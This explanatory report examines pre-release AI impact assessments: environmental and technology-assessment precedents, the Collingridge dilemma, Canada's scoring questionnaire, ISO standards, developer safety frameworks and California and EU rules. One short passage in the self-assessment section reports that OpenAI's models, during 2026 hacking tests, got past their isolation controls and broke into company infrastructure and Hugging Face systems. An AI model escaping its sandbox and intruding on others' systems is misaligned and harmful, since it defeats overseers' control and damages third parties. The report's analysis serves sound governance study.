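# Assessing the societal impact of AI before release: who does it and how it deals with uncertainty

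## What a pre-release impact assessment is and where the idea comes from

An impact assessment is a structured, written judgement, made before a decision, of how that decision will probably affect people and society. US government agencies have written them for roads and dams since the early 1970s. Researchers and governments began applying the practice to artificial intelligence around 2018, and some now want to require assessments of AI research and products before release.

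Suppose a start-up has trained software to spot cancers in medical scans and must decide whether to sell it to hospitals. The company knows how often the software was right on a set of test scans. It probably doesn't know how well the software will work on images from older scanners, whether radiologists will look less carefully at scans the software has marked as clear, or how hospitals will use the time it saves. Some of these unknowns could affect patients more than the software's test accuracy does. How much should the company find out before it sells the software, and who should check its findings? *Ethics and accountability in practice*, from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, describes a similar real case. The institute worked with several healthcare start-ups and NHSX, then the digital unit of England's health service, on an impact assessment for firms that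 apply to use a set of medical images.

Release is the step at which others can use a piece of AI work or build on it. A researcher releases work by publishing a paper. A company does so by launching a product, giving a few chosen customers access, or publishing a model's weights (the learned numbers that make the model work, which anyone who has them can copy). The developer is the organisation that builds the model or system. The deployer is the organisation that puts it to use on or for other people, in this case the hospital. The developer knows the training data, while the hospital knows its patients and staff. This gap in knowledge is wider with a general-purpose model, which people can put to many uses its developer has not chosen, because the developer cannot list the places where it will be used.

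An assessment is first-party if the organisation that made the system carries it out, and third-party if someone independent of that organisation does.

The last basic term is the baseline, which is what would happen without the release. Assessors measure benefits and harms against it. For the cancer software, the baseline is the hospital's radiologists reading scans unaided, with the tumours they miss and the backlog they have. A program that misses one tumour in ten could be much better than that or worse, depending on how many the radiologists miss. The baseline also changes as other products are released. If three rivals already sell similar software, holding this one back protects hardly anybody. An assessor who leaves the baseline vague can reach almost any conclusion, so the baseline is a good thing to check first when reading an assessment.

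### Tests, audits and data protection assessments

A capability or safety test measures what the system itself does, such as what share of tumours a program finds or whether a chatbot will explain how to make a poison. These are model-level effects. Society-level effects appear only once people use the system, so a pre-release test can't show whether radiologists read scans less well after five years of working with the software. An impact assessment uses test results as evidence to argue about consequences. Those conclusions are much less certain than the test results, so assessors may be tempted to stop at what they can measure. *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners* (2022) criticises earlier approaches for reducing "impact" to whatever their procedures could measure.

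Audits are harder to distinguish from impact assessments because people use the word loosely. DataKind UK, in *Understanding the impact of algorithms*, reserves it for an evaluation by someone other than the organisation that deploys the algorithm. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* finds no settled meaning. An "audit" required by law may be a company's assessment of itself or a rigorous review by outsiders with access to the data. The most useful classification is in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Examining the Black Box* (2020), which distinguishes two kinds of audit and two kinds of impact assessment. As *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) summarises them, a bias audit checks only for bias, and a regulatory inspection checks a system against the rules where it operates. An algorithmic risk assessment looks for possible harms before launch, while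 an algorithmic impact evaluation studies effects on people afterwards. A pre-release impact assessment is the risk assessment in this scheme, extended to cover benefits. The pre-release assessor has to predict the decisions and complaints that an auditor of a system in use can examine.

A data protection impact assessment is also done in advance, but its scope is narrower. European law requires one before an organisation handles personal data in a way likely to put people's rights at high risk. For the cancer software, it would cover whose scans the company holds, the legal basis for holding them, and what happens if they leak. It would mostly leave out whether the software changes how doctors work.

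### The environmental impact statement

The model for these assessments is the US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA). According to the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), in *National Environmental Policy Act*, it was the first federal statute to use the impact statement. Congress does not seem to have considered the law momentous, since the Senate passed the bill by voice vote after a single day of hearings.

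The core provision of the *National Environmental Policy Act of 1969* requires a federal agency to attach a detailed statement of environmental impact whenever it proposes legislation or another major action "significantly affecting the quality of the human environment". The agency must describe the alternatives, which by long practice include doing nothing (an early version of the baseline), and list any "irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources". Before finishing the statement, the responsible official must consult other agencies with relevant expertise. The statement and their comments then go to the President and the public.

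NEPA does not oblige an agency to pick the least harmful option. An agency can report that a dam will destroy a valley and still build it. The statement's force comes from the people who read it. Agencies had to reply formally to every comment they received, and *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) credits this rule with opening up agencies that were used to deciding in private. People harmed by an agency's action can also go to court. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022), which draws lessons from NEPA for algorithms, emphasises these lawsuits. Builders had long placed polluting projects in poor neighbourhoods that were already polluted, and the statements did little to stop it. Litigation and growing public anger about environmental racism led to an executive order that told agencies to take the problem into account. The paper argues from this that the structure of the relationship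 (who must answer to whom, and with what consequences) matters more than the list of headings in the document.

That seems right but incomplete. Critics blame NEPA for cost and delay in large part because of the same lawsuits, and an enforceable prediction can still be wrong.

### Technology assessment in Washington and Europe

NEPA ties an assessment to one decision and has the agency that wants to act write it. Congress soon took a different approach to assessing new technology. In 1967 the congressman Emilio Daddario proposed that Congress should have its own means of judging it, and members who felt they had to take the executive branch's experts on trust came to support the idea. One of them told the House in 1972 that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned". The *Technology Assessment Act of 1972* set up an Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to provide "early indications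 of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology.

The word "beneficial" was included because assessment could speed up the development of useful technologies as well as slow harmful ones. *The Genie in the Bottle*, an article in the magazine *Resources* from the time of the founding, pointed out that useful technologies can languish when no single producer stands to profit from them for long. The article also warned that assessment could clarify political choices but never replace them.

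Six senators and six representatives, half from each party, sat on the board of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Committee chairs, the board or the director could request a study. Staff and contractors then brought together outside experts and set out the options, without recommending one. The office produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents in a little over two decades, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. The OTA's budget grew from $2 million in its first year to $21.3 million in its last full year.

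The US Office of Technology Assessment closed on September 29, 1995, after Republicans had won both houses of Congress on a promise to shrink the government. The official reason was that it duplicated the work of other agencies. Ron Packard, who chaired the responsible House subcommittee, granted that the office had done good work but said that the Congressional Research Service and the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, could do the same. The auditor's later record weakens that argument, since it published its first technology assessment in 2002 and had completed only 16 by 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service.

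Two older complaints, that the OTA was biased and that it was slow, probably did more damage. In the 1980s the OTA published sceptical work on President Reagan's planned missile shield, and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused at least one of its divisions of setting out to discredit the programme. Rush Holt, a physicist and former Democratic congressman, later answered that the office could see the technology would not work as claimed, and said so. Hennen and Nierling, in *Taking Stock of TA in Europe and Abroad*, report a common view that Republican suspicion of the OTA as a tool of the Democrats was a decisive factor in the closure. A full report could also take 18 months or more, and by then Congress had sometimes already voted. AI assessments face the same problem, since a developer can release several generations of a model in 18 months.

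Congress never repealed the 1972 Act. It only stopped the money, so in law the office still exists.

By then the idea had spread to Europe. According to the *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* of the European Parliamentary Technology Assessment network (EPTA), the French Parliament concluded after debates on nuclear power, space and cable networks in the early 1980s that it could not judge the government's decisions on technology, and in July 1983 it voted unanimously to create its own assessment office. Others followed in Denmark and the Netherlands in 1986, at the European Parliament in 1987, then in the United Kingdom, Germany and Switzerland, and in Flanders in 2000 (Delvenne, 2008, *Nanotechnology in the framework of Parliamentary Technology Assessment*).

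European countries adapted the model of the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in different ways. In France, members of parliament write the reports themselves after experts brief them. The Danish Board of Technology involved ordinary citizens, for instance through consensus conferences, where a lay panel questions experts and writes its own conclusions. Practitioners of another approach, constructive technology assessment, started from the failure of early warning. They doubted that anyone could forecast the side effects of a finished technology, so they tried to involve users and other affected people in its design from the start.

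The Flemish parliament also closed its institute, and in 2012 Denmark turned its board from a public institution into a private foundation. "Independence also means that nobody will defend you when you are in trouble," the former director of the Flemish institute later said in an interview that Hennen and Nierling quote. The rest still operate. EPTA has 12 full members and 11 associates, including the US auditor that inherited some of the OTA's work. The German office is working on a project about the potential and risks of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. But these bodies advise parliaments and cannot make a developer delay a product or a paper.

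### From dams to algorithms

The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, brought the impact statement to algorithms with a proposal in April 2018. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018) is addressed to public agencies that buy software to make or support decisions about people. Its scheme follows the environmental model fairly closely. An agency reviews a system before acquiring it and discloses what it plans to use. The public gets a period to comment, and people can then challenge the agency if they think it has not dealt with their concerns. The agency has to renew the assessment later.

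Others used the name for rather different kinds of assessment. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* recounts that the Canadian government began to require its own agencies to complete a checklist version. The Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019, a bill in the US Congress, would have put a similar duty on companies with large numbers of users. Facebook and Google commissioned human rights impact assessments of their products.

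The original 2018 scheme assumes that the system, the agency using it and the people it affects are all known. This assumption holds well when a welfare office buys a fraud detector, but not when a general-purpose model or a paper about a new training method is released, because its uses are still open.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the standard account of this difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He wrote that while a technology is young and can still be controlled, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify intervening, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

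Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, identifies two conditions for avoiding a technology's bad effects. Someone must know that the effects exist or are coming, and it must still be possible to change the technology to avoid them. The dilemma is that these conditions seldom hold at the same time. Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 its makers could have changed almost anything about it, but nobody could foresee the smog or the trouble with leaded petrol. Decades later everyone could see the effects, but by then so many other things depended on the car that changing it meant changing them too. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that effects are hard to foresee early on, even with effort, because young technologies are still changing and their effects appear only as people build them into products, spread them and come to depend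 on them.

Read strictly, Collingridge's dilemma would make a pre-release assessment close to worthless, since release usually comes before a technology's consequences can be known. Croy thinks the strict reading goes too far because foresight comes in degrees. Someone thinking about the electric car in 1990 could say far more about its consequences than anyone could about the petrol car in 1908. By the same reasoning, an assessor should be able to say a good deal about cancer software for hospitals, which resembles products already in use, and much less about a general-purpose model with new abilities. The difficulty of changing course after release also varies. A company can withdraw a product that runs on its own servers, at least until customers depend on it, but it cannot recall weights that thousands of people have copied. Collingridge's remedy was to favour decisions that are easy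 to correct.

People who take the dilemma seriously still disagree about who should do the assessing. Some would leave it to developers, because they know the system best before release. Others think a company preparing to launch a product can't judge it well, and want outside auditors or governments to do it. Research often has no product or customer yet, so one proposal is for funders and conferences to ask for an assessment before they fund or publish the work. Others would give the task to deployers and the people their systems affect, because the effects depend on where and how a system runs. Critics of early control, such as Adam Thierer in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018), would prefer rules that apply after release, in response to actual harm.

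## What the duty would require of whoever bears it

An assessment follows much the same steps whether a developer, an outside auditor or a welfare office carries it out. The assessor has to establish that the duty applies, identify whom the release will affect, and compare the likely benefits and harms with the baseline and with other options. The next step is to choose safeguards, after which somebody has to decide whether to go ahead and sign the decision. The assessor then publishes the result and revises it when circumstances change.

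There is no single agreed form for an AI impact assessment. *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024) cites a review that found 38 methods by 2021. They varied widely in topic and format, and most dealt with human rights or ethics. An international standard and a Canadian government questionnaire are detailed enough to follow step by step.

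The standard is ISO/IEC 42005, which the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published in May 2025 for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI (ISO, 2025). It is guidance, and *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) points out that a company can't be certified for following it. A company can be certified under a companion standard on managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), ISO/IEC 42001 requires an impact assessment where a system could strongly affect people or society, but it governs a company's processes and not the sale of any particular system. A certificate is therefore evidence that a company has a way of assessing impacts, but little evidence that any given assessment was good.

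Most Canadian federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they automate decisions about people. The assessment has 65 questions about risk and 41 about safeguards, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The answers produce a score, which puts the system in one of four impact levels.

### When the duty applies and what counts as release

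Canada ties the duty to administrative decisions, those that can affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes any system, whether or not it uses AI, that replaces or assists an official's judgment at any stage of the decision, even one that only writes a summary for the officer who decides. A program that rejects applicants under 18 because the regulations set that age is exempt, since it doesn't replace anyone's judgment.

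The system must also be in production, meaning that it affects real clients. A welfare office must do an assessment if a new tool helps decide a few hundred live claims in a pilot, but not if the office only runs the tool on old claims in a test lab. The government excludes research to avoid burdening researchers or discouraging experiments.

These rules suit a government that buys or builds tools for its own use. They help less with other kinds of release. A paper on a new training method has no clients, and any effect comes through the people who build on it. Published model weights have no clients at first either, and since the developer can't recall them, an assessment that waits for real clients comes too late. Limited access is closer to a pilot, and Canada's test works quite well there because the duty begins when outputs affect real people, however few.

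A duty that covered only release in the strict sense would leave out a bank that develops a lending model, keeps it in-house and uses it to decide outsiders' loans. The definition in ISO's standard includes such a bank, since it extends to organisations "developing, providing, or using products or services" that rely on AI. A research paper is harder to fit under that wording, as it is neither a product nor a service.

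ISO otherwise lets each organisation decide when a full assessment is needed. The final draft of the standard suggests a short preliminary assessment of each system, followed by a full one only if the system is "high-risk", which the organisation defines for itself. This makes sense for a company with hundreds of minor tools, which could hardly write a full assessment of each. But it also lets a company that wants to avoid full assessments define high risk so narrowly that none of its systems qualify. Under a legal duty, someone other than the company would have to define high risk.

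### Whom the release affects

For the welfare office, the people affected include claimants, their families, caseworkers and probably landlords waiting for rent. ISO uses the term "interested party" for anyone who can affect a decision, be affected by it, or believe they are affected, and its standard has separate headings for people affected directly and for others. Canada's questions focus on clients. They cover disabled people, disadvantaged groups, how well the system performs for people of different backgrounds, and effects on ecosystems.

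The assessor can draw up such a list only for a particular use. This is why the EU AI Act, which requires some deployers to assess effects on fundamental rights, is built around uses. *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) breaks a use into five parts: the purpose, the deployer, the people subject to it, the technical capability and the field. The welfare office can fill in all five in a few minutes, but the developer of a general-purpose model knows only the technical capability, and perhaps only part of it.

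Solaiman, Talat and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society*, worked out which effects an assessor can study before anyone has chosen a use. They brought together thirty experts from companies, universities, civil society and government to discuss generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images, audio or video. The group named seven categories that an assessor can evaluate in the base system:

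- bias and stereotypes
- cultural values and sensitive content
- unequal performance
- privacy and data protection
- financial costs
- environmental costs
- the labour of people who prepare data and moderate content

Besides these model-level effects, there are society-level effects, which fall into five more categories: trustworthiness and autonomy; inequality, marginalisation and violence; concentration of authority; labour and creativity; and the wider environment. Some subjects, such as privacy, come up at both levels. A tester can check whether a model repeats personal details from its training data, but not whether people will behave differently because they expect a machine to read what they write.

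The model-level tests also have gaps. Solaiman and colleagues note that bias tests mostly follow the categories protected by US and UN guidelines. A developer who trains a model on South Asian data might pass all of these tests without checking for caste bias. Testers also sometimes check a multilingual model only in English.

A general-purpose model has too many uses for its developer to assess the societal effects of each one. If the developer distinguishes 20 fields, 10 purposes in each and 5 kinds of deployer, there are 1,000 uses, each with its own affected people and its own baseline. Some effects also appear only across many uses. If ten thousand firms each replace one translator with the same model, no firm's assessment will show what happened to translation as a trade. The developer can realistically assess a sample of likely uses and state which ones it has left out.

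Misuse makes the list even longer. ISO's final draft defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as something that can result from the readily predictable behaviour of intended users, and a fraudster who downloads published weights is hardly an intended user. An assessor could include him under the standard's separate heading for unintended uses, but could easily fill in that heading without thinking of him.

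Experts also disagree on how far ahead to look. Solaiman and colleagues consider only harms that are already documented or that follow directly from current methods, and leave out existential risk. *AI Risk Profiles* (Sherman and Eisenberg, 2023) includes long-term and existential risk among the nine categories in its template for reporting risks before deployment.

### The baseline and the alternatives

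Suppose the welfare office decides 1,000,000 benefit claims a year, and its caseworkers get 8% (80,000) wrong. A company offers a tool that gets 6% (60,000) wrong. But in a group of 100,000 claimants, say people with irregular earnings, wrong decisions rise from 8,000 to 12,000, while among the other 900,000 they fall from 72,000 to 48,000. The table adds two other options the office might consider. All the numbers are invented.

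| Option | Errors in the group of 100,000 | Errors among the other 900,000 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers decide everything, as now | 8,000 | 72,000 | 80,000 |
| The tool decides everything | 12,000 | 48,000 | 60,000 |
| Caseworkers decide the group's claims, the tool decides the rest | 8,000 | 48,000 | 56,000 |
| Caseworkers decide everything, with better training and checks (5% wrong) | 5,000 | 45,000 | 50,000 |

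Compared with the office as it is now, the tool prevents 20,000 wrong decisions a year but makes one group worse off. If the office could cut its caseworkers' error rate to 5% for the same money, that would be the fairer baseline, and the tool would be worse for everybody. If instead the office is about to lose a third of its staff and expects the caseworkers' error rate to rise to 13%, that group would suffer 13,000 errors without the tool and 12,000 with it, so the tool would be better for everybody.

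If caseworkers make errors at the same rate in both groups, the tool helps both groups when that rate is above 12% and hurts both when it is below about 5.3%. Between these figures, one group gains and the other loses. The vendor will probably want to compare the tool with the office in a bad year, while the caseworkers' union will probably prefer a comparison with the office after a training programme, and both comparisons could be honest.

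The table also shows why an assessor should look for options beyond yes and no. Splitting the claims gives fewer errors than using the tool for all of them, and it leaves the group no worse off than today. The split would need a reliable way to recognise the group's claims when they arrive. That is feasible when the group is defined by irregular earnings, but if it were an ethnic minority, sorting claims that way could be unlawful or offensive, even with the same numbers.

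Neither document does much to make organisations draw these comparisons. No clause heading in ISO's standard mentions a baseline or the option of not going ahead, and neither do the headings of the example template in the final draft. An organisation could complete the template without recording how well its staff do the job now.

Canada comes somewhat closer. In its third review of the rules, the Government of Canada proposed adding questions about why a department wants to automate. The current questionnaire has a section on this, which covers the expected benefits and performance against targets. But meeting a target doesn't show whether a tool does better than the present staff. A tool that gets 6% of claims wrong meets a target of 94% accuracy whether the caseworkers get 8% wrong or 5%.

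*Impact Matters!* (Züger, State and Winter, 2026) uses a more demanding test. Its criteria for AI in the public interest include a public argument for why a project uses AI at all and why it outperforms the alternatives. The method is designed for outsiders who examine projects already in use, but a department could answer the same questions before it buys anything.

### Likelihood, severity and Canada's score

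An assessor needs to know how likely each effect is, how bad it would be and who would bear it. CMS's *ISO/IEC 42005:2025*, a law firm's summary of the standard, mentions the likelihood and magnitude of each impact, and an annex that sorts harms and benefits under headings such as fairness, privacy, reliability and environmental impact. This gives an organisation a fairly complete list of what to assess, but the organisation has to work out the likelihoods and magnitudes itself.

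They can be hard to find in a general sample. If the welfare office tests the tool on 1,000 claims drawn at random, only about 100 will come from the group. If the tool gets 12 of those wrong, its true error rate for the group could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 20%, so the office can't tell whether the group would do better or worse than under caseworkers, who get 8% wrong. If the office instead tested 1,000 claims from the group and the tool again got 12% wrong, the plausible range would narrow to 10–14%. An office that tests only a general sample could buy the tool in good faith and never notice the problem.

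A good overall score can also hide a poor choice of what to measure. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Six Takeaways from Experts on AI Impact Assessments* describes a health company that uses past spending to identify patients who need extra care. Its system may predict spending very well and still miss people of colour who need that care, because they may spend less at the same level of clinical risk.

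The severity of errors matters as much as their number. The tool prevents 24,000 errors outside the group and adds 4,000 inside it, so it does more harm than good overall if each added error is more than six times as harmful as each one avoided. That could plausibly happen if, for example, the added errors were refusals that leave people without food money and the avoided ones were small overpayments.

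Canada combines all this into one score by adding up points for the answers to risk questions, to a maximum of 169. The score as a percentage of that maximum determines the level: up to 25% is Level I (little to no impact), up to 50% is Level II, up to 75% is Level III, and anything higher is Level IV (very high impact). Some of the questions concern how long effects last and whether they are reversible.

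The advantage is that departments answer the same questions and the public can compare the results. But the weights are odd, because the section on data carries up to 55 points, slightly more than the 52 for impacts on people. An earlier version from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat also gave data slightly more, with 44 points against 42. A system that scored the maximum on every impact question and zero elsewhere would get 31%, which is Level II, or "moderate impact". This exact case is unlikely, since a system that harmful would pick up points in other sections too. Still, with a single total, mild answers about other things can lower the rating of a system that has a grave effect.

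The rule for missing information is worse. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments that don't know an answer to "select the lowest score option". This is cautious for safeguard questions, where a lower score gives the department less credit, but for risk questions it makes a system look safer when the department knows less about it. A welfare office that hasn't tested its tool on the group could get a lower risk score than one that has tested it and found the 12%.

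Sherman and Eisenberg explain why no scoring method fully avoids such problems. Counting risks treats them all as equally likely and serious. Without data on actual harm, weighting them depends on the assessor's judgment. In their profiles of five well-known AI systems, they chose a yes or no for each category as the more conservative option, but they admit that this can also mislead readers. Züger and colleagues think nobody can sensibly calculate whether AI's environmental benefits outweigh its harms for the whole world, and want assessors to weigh them case by case.

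### Safeguards and the risk that remains

Residual risk is the risk that remains after the planned safeguards. Suppose caseworkers recheck every decision the tool makes about the group. If they catch a third of the 12,000 errors, 8,000 remain, as many as before the tool. If they mostly accept the tool's decisions and catch one error in twenty, 11,400 remain. Whether the tool is worth buying may well depend on which of these happens, and the office has little way of knowing before it tries. Sherman and Eisenberg found it hard to evaluate how well most safeguards work, and warned readers not to confuse reducing a risk with eliminating it.

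Canada gives departments up to 77 points for safeguards such as consultation, data quality checks, audit trails and a way for clients to appeal. A department that earns at least 80% of these points, in practice 62, takes 15% off its risk score. A system with 90 risk points, or 53% of the maximum, is at Level III. With 61 safeguard points it gets no deduction and stays there, but with 62 its score falls to 76.5, or 45%, which puts it at Level II. The deduction is the same whichever safeguards earn the points, and nobody has to estimate how many wrong decisions they would prevent.

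That one point can have real consequences. Under the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a human must make the final decision at Levels III and IV, while at Levels I and II the system may decide without direct human involvement. (The government amended the directive in June 2025, as the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* records.)

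### Who decides, and by what rule

In Canada, the senior official in charge of the programme that will use the system is responsible for the assessment. Under the 2023 text, systems at Levels I and II need no special approval, Level III systems need approval from the head of the department, and Level IV systems need approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* explains that outside experts must also review systems at Level II and above.

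The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that sorts work on employment insurance claims record a risk score of 30. This is 18% of the current maximum and 24% of the earlier one, which puts the system at Level I on either scale. Because of that level, the department did not have to get an expert review or notify clients.

No score requires a refusal. A higher level adds conditions and requires sign-off from someone more senior, but the minister or official who signs can still approve or refuse for any reason. CMS reports a similar arrangement in the ISO standard, where each organisation decides who signs off, when it needs outside validation and what it counts as a sensitive or prohibited use. ISO also lists the organisation's own "risk appetite" among the factors that shape the process.

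So the welfare office still has to choose a rule. If it wants the fewest wrong decisions and must choose between today's caseworkers and the tool, it buys the tool. If it refuses to make any group worse off, it keeps the caseworkers. If it insists on equal error rates, it also keeps the caseworkers, and it must reject the plan to split the claims, because the group's error rate would stay at 8% while everybody else's fell to 5.3%. Rejecting that plan seems perverse, since the plan would leave nobody worse off than today, but the rule requires it. Discrimination law may settle the choice in some countries, but a duty to assess does not. It requires the office to find out about the 4,000 extra errors, and the office can then buy the tool anyway and still comply fully.

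A legislature that wants a particular outcome therefore has to write the decision rule into the law, or name someone who can refuse.

### What the assessor publishes and when it changes

Canadian departments must publish the final results in English and French on a government website before the system goes into production. They must also publish the expert review or a plain-language summary of it. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that the experts examine the questionnaire as well as the system, which would at least give them a chance to question doubtful answers. The final draft of the ISO standard recommends making documentation available to interested parties "where appropriate", so a company could follow it without publishing anything.

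The published version should also include the baseline and the figures for each group, which would take up half a page. If the welfare office reports only that wrong decisions will fall from 80,000 to 60,000, nobody outside the office can see how each group is affected.

Several teams have tried to design better reports. Most existing ones describe the system, its risks and the planned safeguards, but only briefly mention how people will use it. Bogucka and colleagues built a template around specific uses, with help from 14 practitioners and 6 compliance experts, and filled it in for an app that assists people in meetings. Thirteen other practitioners and experts then compared it with a conventional report. They found that the new version was more complete and covered a broader range of impacts, and that both versions were easy to adapt to other uses. The group was small, and eight of the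 thirteen worked at the company whose app it was. They judged how complete the report looked, but nobody checked whether its predictions came true.

The choice of template also affects the assessment. Bogucka and colleagues cite an experiment in which students played different roles in an organisation and filled in three templates. The design of the form influenced which risks they saw and whom they held responsible.

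An assessment also goes out of date. Canadian departments complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again just before production, to check that it still describes the system they built. After that, they review it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. ISO lists more reasons to reassess, including new users, new data, a change in performance and new laws. Its final draft recommends reassessing before making a change that calls for it.

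Both leave much to judgment. Under the Canadian guide, moving the tool to a new group of clients counts as a significant change, while a security patch doesn't, nor does retraining that has no significant effect on how the model functions. But retraining could leave the tool's overall error rate at 6% while raising the group's from 12% to 15%. The office would find this out only if it measured the group's rate separately after each retraining. It could commit in advance to reopening the assessment if that rate passed, say, 13%.

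## The view that developers should assess their own systems

The main reason for leaving assessment to developers is that they have access and knowledge that outsiders lack. Before a release, the developer is often the only organisation that has the system. A start-up that makes software for detecting cancer in scans, for example, knows which hospitals supplied its training scans, which scans the software got wrong and which fixes its engineers tried and abandoned. An outsider would have to know that this information existed before asking for it.

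Developers also see problems first, sometimes well before release. In 2026, while OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could hack, the models got past the controls meant to isolate them. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, they broke into parts of the company's own research infrastructure and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. This damage occurred before an assessor brought in just before release would have started work.

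A developer can also act on what it finds. It can retrain the model, drop a feature, launch to fewer customers or wait. An outside assessor can recommend these steps or, at most, block the release. In Collingridge's terms, the developer is working when change is easiest.

The remaining argument is that if a company's own officers sign a statement that the risks are acceptable, the company can't later blame a careless auditor. People also tend to check a document more carefully when their name is on it.

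All this makes a very good case for having developers do the testing, but a weaker one for letting them judge the results. Knowing how often the software misses a tumour on an old scanner doesn't make the start-up better placed than patients to decide how many missed tumours are acceptable. The hospital probably knows more than the start-up about society-level effects, such as whether radiologists grow careless.

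### How developers do it now

Twelve AI companies published safety frameworks after a summit in Seoul in 2024. A safety framework is a standing policy setting out which dangerous abilities a company will test its models for and which safeguards it will want if it finds them. When the company launches a model, it usually also publishes a system card with that model's test results. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from established risk management. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they assign responsibility. Lawmakers increasingly rely on the frameworks to hold companies to account, although each company wrote its own.

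OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, shows the process in some detail. It covers OpenAI's frontier models (general-purpose models about as capable as any of their time) and four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control over a model. For cyberattacks, OpenAI distinguishes three tiers of ability. A Tier 1 model gives about as much help as public sources. A Tier 2 model removes bottlenecks for small groups of attackers, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A Tier 3 model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help.

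Before a launch, OpenAI runs tests that are easy to repeat to see whether the model might have reached a new tier. If it might have, the company looks for further evidence, such as attempts by human experts to misuse the model. If it then judges the residual risk too high, it adds more safeguards before deploying the model. If it judges the risk acceptable, it records why, and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would no longer hold.

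OpenAI treats missing evidence more cautiously than Canada does. Canadian departments choose the lowest score when they don't know an answer, whereas OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule out that they had.

For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI also uses the tools available in 2021 as a baseline. A model reaches Tier 2 if it gives a novice meaningful help beyond those tools. The fixed date stops the company from arguing that its model adds no danger because rival models are already as dangerous. But it also means the test does not measure how much danger a release would add today.

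Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an older and partly overlapping policy, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI applied this policy in September 2026 when it rated its new model Astra "Critical" for hacking ability, a level it had never given a model before. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the rating required the company to add stronger safeguards.

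The process now starts well before release. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out three stages. During research, the company keeps a model in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. Once staff begin to use the model, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and monitors it closely. When customers get access, the company also has to guard against large-scale misuse. A model must pass one review before staff can use it and another before release.

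OpenAI also wants safety cases, which are structured written arguments, backed by evidence, about how risky something is. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before developers continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Of everything companies now produce, a safety case comes closest to an impact assessment, because its writers have to reach a conclusion and defend it. OpenAI still calls safety cases an aspiration and doubts that anyone can easily make them as rigorous for AI as for aircraft, because models become more complex in unplanned ways at each new level of ability.

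### What California and the EU require

Self-assessment is no longer entirely voluntary. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about serious incidents. According to *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi and twelve others, 2026), the law relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it because they hold much of the technical expertise. Government bodies can then check the companies' claims.

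SB 53 also addresses a version of the Collingridge dilemma. If lawmakers act early, they may lock in rules that don't work, and if they wait, people may get hurt. The law is partly a way to collect evidence for later legislation. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own published framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but the law doesn't set a level of acceptable risk. The fine is small for a company with billions in revenue, so the embarrassment would probably matter more.

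In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can follow a Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code has more detailed rules on who does what inside the company. Its Commitment 8, which the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets, divides the work into four responsibilities:

- risk oversight, which means supervising how the company handles risk and is normally a job for the board
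- risk ownership, which means managing the risks directly and falls to the executives who run research or products
- support and monitoring, which means helping those executives and keeping an eye on them
- risk assurance, which means checking whether the whole arrangement works and telling the overseers

Companies must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy attitude to risk. The idea, which comes from other safety-critical industries, is to separate the people who want to launch a product from the people who check it, though they can all work for the same company.

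### Catastrophes and everyday effects

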